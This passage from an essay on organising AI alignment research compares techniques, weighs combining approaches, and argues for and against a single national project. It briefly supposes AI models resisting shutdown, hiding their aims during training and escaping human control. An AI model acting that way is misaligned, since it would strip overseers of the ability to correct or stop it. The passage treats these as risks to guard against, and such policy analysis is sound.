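| Human feedback: people rate a model's answers | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI feedback: another model rates them, using written principles | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate: two AI systems argue before a human judge | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering: researchers find and alter concepts inside a model | No | Yes | No | No |
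| Scientist AI: a system that explains the world but has no goals | Yes | No | Unclear | No |

The first four techniques all assume that judging work is easier than doing it. An experiment that tested this assumption using any one of them would teach researchers something about all four. Sharing results widely is less dangerous when approaches are related in this way, because researchers who leave one approach can still find evidence for it while working on another.

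Scientist AI is closer to Zollman's new method. Its designers' long-term plan involves training a new kind of system from scratch, so ordinary work on today's models would reveal little about how well it performs. If all researchers lost interest after a few disappointing trials, they might get no further evidence that could change their minds. A project could therefore let teams on related approaches share results freely and reserve special protection for approaches that other work can't test.

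### Choosing one approach or combining several

In the simulations, a community succeeds when everyone adopts the better method. Alignment researchers may not need to agree on a single method, because a developer can apply several techniques to the same system. Dung and Mai compare this approach to nuclear safety, where engineers combine reliable reactors with monitoring and emergency plans.

In their example, a single technique with a 1 percent chance of failing leaves a 1 percent risk. Ten techniques that each have a 10 percent chance of failing leave a risk of one in ten billion, if their failures are unrelated and any one technique is enough to keep the system safe. But if all ten fail under the same conditions, the risk is still 10 percent.

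A weaker technique can therefore be a more useful addition than a stronger one. Suppose a developer already has a technique that fails 10 percent of the time and wants to add another. A similar technique also fails 10 percent of the time overall, but 80 percent of the time when the first one does, so both would fail 8 percent of the time. With an unrelated technique that fails 30 percent of the time, both would fail only 3 percent of the time. A funder who ranked techniques by how well each one worked alone would wrongly choose the similar one.

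A developer might therefore want the worse alignment method as well as the better one, which is a reason for lasting variety that the bandit models don't include.

Techniques that are used together have to work in the same system. Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering all fit the usual way of building models. Dung and Mai think it would take substantial research to find out whether Scientist AI can be combined with them. A field that uses many layers of protection may still have to choose which kind of AI to apply them to.

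Combining techniques is also one of the better reasons to pool resources. Dung and Mai find that debate and representation engineering would together cover almost all of the seven conditions they studied, if the two techniques are compatible. Testing this would require building debate into the training of a leading model, which they think the large AI companies are well placed to do. A national project would also be well placed to run this test if it had specialists in both techniques and its own large models.

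### Keeping approaches in reserve

Unlike the simulated researchers in Zollman's model, real researchers can return to an idea that everyone has dropped, so the model may exaggerate how permanent the mistake is. Dung and Mai recommend keeping some alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change. For example, if models began to resist shutdown, developers would benefit from having a training method ready that makes resistance less likely.

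Debate, an alignment method proposed in 2018, shows that an approach can survive for years without wide use. In 2025 Dung and Mai knew of no leading model that used it, but theorists had kept studying it and proved new results in 2023. This is only weak evidence about whether an abandoned approach can be revived, because the field had never abandoned debate.

How easily a project could revive an approach would depend on what records and staff it had kept. Reviving a technique that developers add to a finished model may take little more than good records and a few people who understand it, but reviving an approach that requires a different kind of AI could take years of preparation. A reserve team is therefore most valuable for the approaches that are hardest to restart, which are also likely to be the most expensive to maintain.

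### Deadlines and mistakes that nobody can undo

Searching separately takes time, and alignment researchers may not have much. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align AI far more capable than people, even with AI helping with the research. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

A short deadline can make the slower research method the more dangerous one. Suppose a group that shares everything takes two years to choose between two approaches and chooses wrongly 15 percent of the time, while separate teams take five years and choose wrongly 5 percent of the time. If developers will wait for the answer, the separate teams are more reliable. But if developers will release a powerful system after three years regardless, a decision based on the separate teams' incomplete results might have a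 40 percent chance of being wrong, compared with 15 percent for the group that shares everything.

However, taking longer to reduce the chance of error is easier to justify when a mistake would be irreversible. Cutting that chance from 15 to 5 percent may not be worth three more years of work if a wrong choice only wastes money, but it may be if people could permanently lose control of AI. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that developers may be unable to solve alignment by trial and error because they could not recover from losing control of a system more powerful than themselves.

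In the bandit models, the only permanent mistake is dropping a better method. With a very powerful AI system, adopting a bad method could also be permanent, because the first serious failure might leave nobody able to try another. That makes testing before release more valuable, including tests by people who don't share the developers' assumptions.

The two considerations conflict only if the deadline is fixed. A developer who can delay a release has time for a slower search, but the delays under discussion are short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Lifland's group estimates that such a rule would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five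 months. That delay would leave time for another round of tests, but not for separate teams to develop rival approaches over several years.

### Three ways to organise the research

Consolidation is not a choice between two extremes. The table compares independent laboratories with two forms of national project.

| | Independent laboratories that publish | One project with one research plan | One project with parallel teams and outside funding |
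|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Anyone can see what the laboratories publish | Staff share results, while outsiders may see little | Leaders can schedule sharing between teams, and outside groups publish |
| Allocation | Each laboratory and funder decides | One body decides | One body decides inside the project, and other funders decide outside it |
| Resources | Laboratories have their own, and the largest have far more | The project holds them in common | The project holds most of them and may lend some |
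| Main gain | An unusual idea has several chances of support | Large experiments, and methods designed to work together | Large experiments without relying entirely on one judgement |
| Main loss | Repeated work, and little support for methods that hurt business | One mistaken decision can end an approach | Higher costs, and protections that leaders can remove |

Amodei's account of Anthropic's strategy is a case for the first arrangement. A company that publishes a good safety method lets its competitors adopt it, and a company known for responsible practices attracts staff its competitors also want. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", though he accepts that commercial competition also pushes companies in the other direction.

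If companies published everything, each could still keep pursuing its own approach, but they have similar commercial incentives. If a method makes products much less capable, ten companies may all reject it.

The most ambitious version of this arrangement is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the United States and China delay the arrival of AI far more capable than humans from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the centres that train the most advanced models would publish their designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Several companies in several countries would reach similar levels of ability. Plan A therefore combines very wide sharing with many separate decision-makers and a long deadline. The deadline would give researchers time to return to an approach they had dropped too soon, but only if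 the two governments kept to the agreement.

A single research plan would suit a problem people already understood. If debate and representation engineering were clearly the right approaches to use together, one director could assign everyone to combine them, and the project would waste little effort. But the plan would do badly if the combination had a weakness nobody had noticed, because no other team would have an alternative ready.

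The third arrangement is meant to avoid this. The idea of parallel teams comes from Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, and the reasoning for outside funding comes from OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. OpenAI argues that large laboratories are best placed to do research that requires leading models and a lot of computing power. It wants independent groups to test other assumptions and pursue theoretical ideas that don't fit any one organisation's plans. Their work would matter most if today's methods stopped working on more advanced systems. OpenAI made its grant to the UK's Alignment Project on this basis and did not help choose the recipients.

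Under this division of labour, a theorist can work outside the project on a small grant, and a team inside can run an expensive experiment that the leaders support. But an approach that needs large experiments and lacks the leaders' support cannot be pursued in either place. Scientist AI could be in this position if a project decided against it. Outside funders could make such experiments possible only if they also controlled some of the project's computing time or had enough money to buy their own.

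### Secrecy between teams and secrecy from outsiders

A national project would probably be partly secret. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that leading AI research is vulnerable to spying and sabotage, and that the Chinese government has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If so, anything that helps outside researchers examine the project's models could also help a foreign government copy them.

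Secrecy could preserve a variety of ideas if it kept teams inside the project from adopting each other's approaches too soon. But the teams would also need different methods and some protection from a director who could see all their results and shut down any team.

Secrecy around the whole project keeps out the people who are most likely to question assumptions that everyone inside accepts. It also makes failed work easier to hide. Suppose 20 teams test a worthless method, and each has a 5 percent chance of getting a false success. There is a 64 percent chance at least one of them will report that the method works. Anyone who saw all 20 results would suspect luck, but outside critics wouldn't see the failures if the project released only its successes.

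Teams inside the project could have the same problem if secrecy also kept them from sharing results with each other. They might repeat experiments that had already failed for another team, or build on a result without knowing that others had been unable to reproduce it.

A project could reduce these problems by guarding its models closely while letting teams exchange results, including failures, on set dates. Outside reviewers could get security clearance and full access to the records. But the government would then decide who could be a critic, and researchers from other countries might be unable to get clearance. The project also couldn't publish all its alignment results, because some can reveal how a model works or how to defeat its safeguards.

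Plan A would instead publish all the research. Its supporters expect openness to speed up work on safety and to expose dangerous practices and hidden biases in AI systems. They would rely on an international agreement to stop anyone from using the published research to race ahead. Publishing everything is much riskier without such an agreement, so the case for secrecy depends heavily on relations with China.

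### The case for a single project

The best argument for consolidation is that pooled computing power would let more teams test their ideas on leading models. These experiments are among the most important because a method that works on a small model may fail on a leading one, but most researchers can't run them today. Wider access could increase the range of approaches explored, even if one body chose among them.

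A public project could also fund safety methods that make AI less useful. Dung and Mai call this loss of usefulness a "safety tax". They consider Scientist AI one of the most promising approaches on paper, but expect private laboratories to avoid it because they would fall behind. They argue that a publicly funded programme would not face the same commercial pressure and, with enough money, might be better placed to pursue Scientist AI. This argument is stronger than a general appeal to scale because it identifies an approach that the current arrangement is likely to neglect.

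Commercial pressure affects how cautious companies are as well as which methods they choose. Hastings-Woodhouse noted in 2025 that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a less careful competitor overtook it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A single American project could stop for a safety problem without losing customers to another company.

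More attempts help the search for a solution, where one success may be enough, but they can make releasing dangerous systems riskier, since a single failure may be enough to cause a disaster. If ten developers each had a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, and their risks were unrelated, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18 percent, compared with 2 percent for a single developer with the same level of care. But a plan that merged only alignment research would leave all ten developers in place.

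Some of these benefits don't require a merger. Amodei wants laws that would make every leading company assess its risks, admit outside evaluators and limit how fast it uses AI to improve AI. Common rules could ease the pressure on companies to cut corners while leaving their research separate. An American merger also wouldn't end competition with China. Lifland thinks the United States' lead is far too small for it to slow down for as long as safety requires, so it would probably need an international agreement with or without a national project.

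### The case against

The main objection to a national project is that a single body could make the same mistake in all its research. In Dung and Mai's analysis, the cheapest alignment methods share almost all their weaknesses with one another and fit most easily into existing systems. A director who wanted quick progress could fund several of them, describe the programme as varied, and still have little protection against a model that hid its aims early in training. Ten companies could make the same choice, but outside funders would still be free to support other methods.

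Politics might also influence the choice. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer argues that government ownership would make officials decide which companies to support and which technical solutions to develop. He believes competition is a better way to discover which ideas work. His argument is about AI in general and fits commercial products better than alignment, because customers may never notice whether a model has hidden aims and may not pay for a safer model that does less. But his point about officials applies to any national project, however well markets work.

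A government might also want something other than the most careful research. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for companies after a September White House meeting with technology leaders as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. A project under an administration with those priorities might find it hard to defend a team whose results supported delay. Another administration could have different priorities, but frequent changes of direction would harm research that takes many years.

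The loss of dissenting staff could do more lasting damage. Hastings-Woodhouse expects people within a project to disagree about danger, and warns that organisations naturally favour those with less cautious views. She recommends a formal dissent process like the one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection. An employee could appeal, and could stay anonymous by having someone else present the case. Fear of retaliation has often kept people in other agencies from using such channels, and it is unclear whether existing law would protect those who use them.

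This process would suit a researcher who thought a training run was dangerous, but it would be less useful to one who thought the project was neglecting a good approach. A panel can stop a dangerous model by upholding an objection to it, but somebody still has to give an unpopular idea money, staff and computing power.

Researchers who disagree with their employer currently have some power because they can leave. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. A single project would remove most of the pressure to compete for researchers. Someone who resigned could continue with theory or small experiments, but might find no other employer with comparable models, and secrecy rules could prevent them from taking their unfinished work with them.
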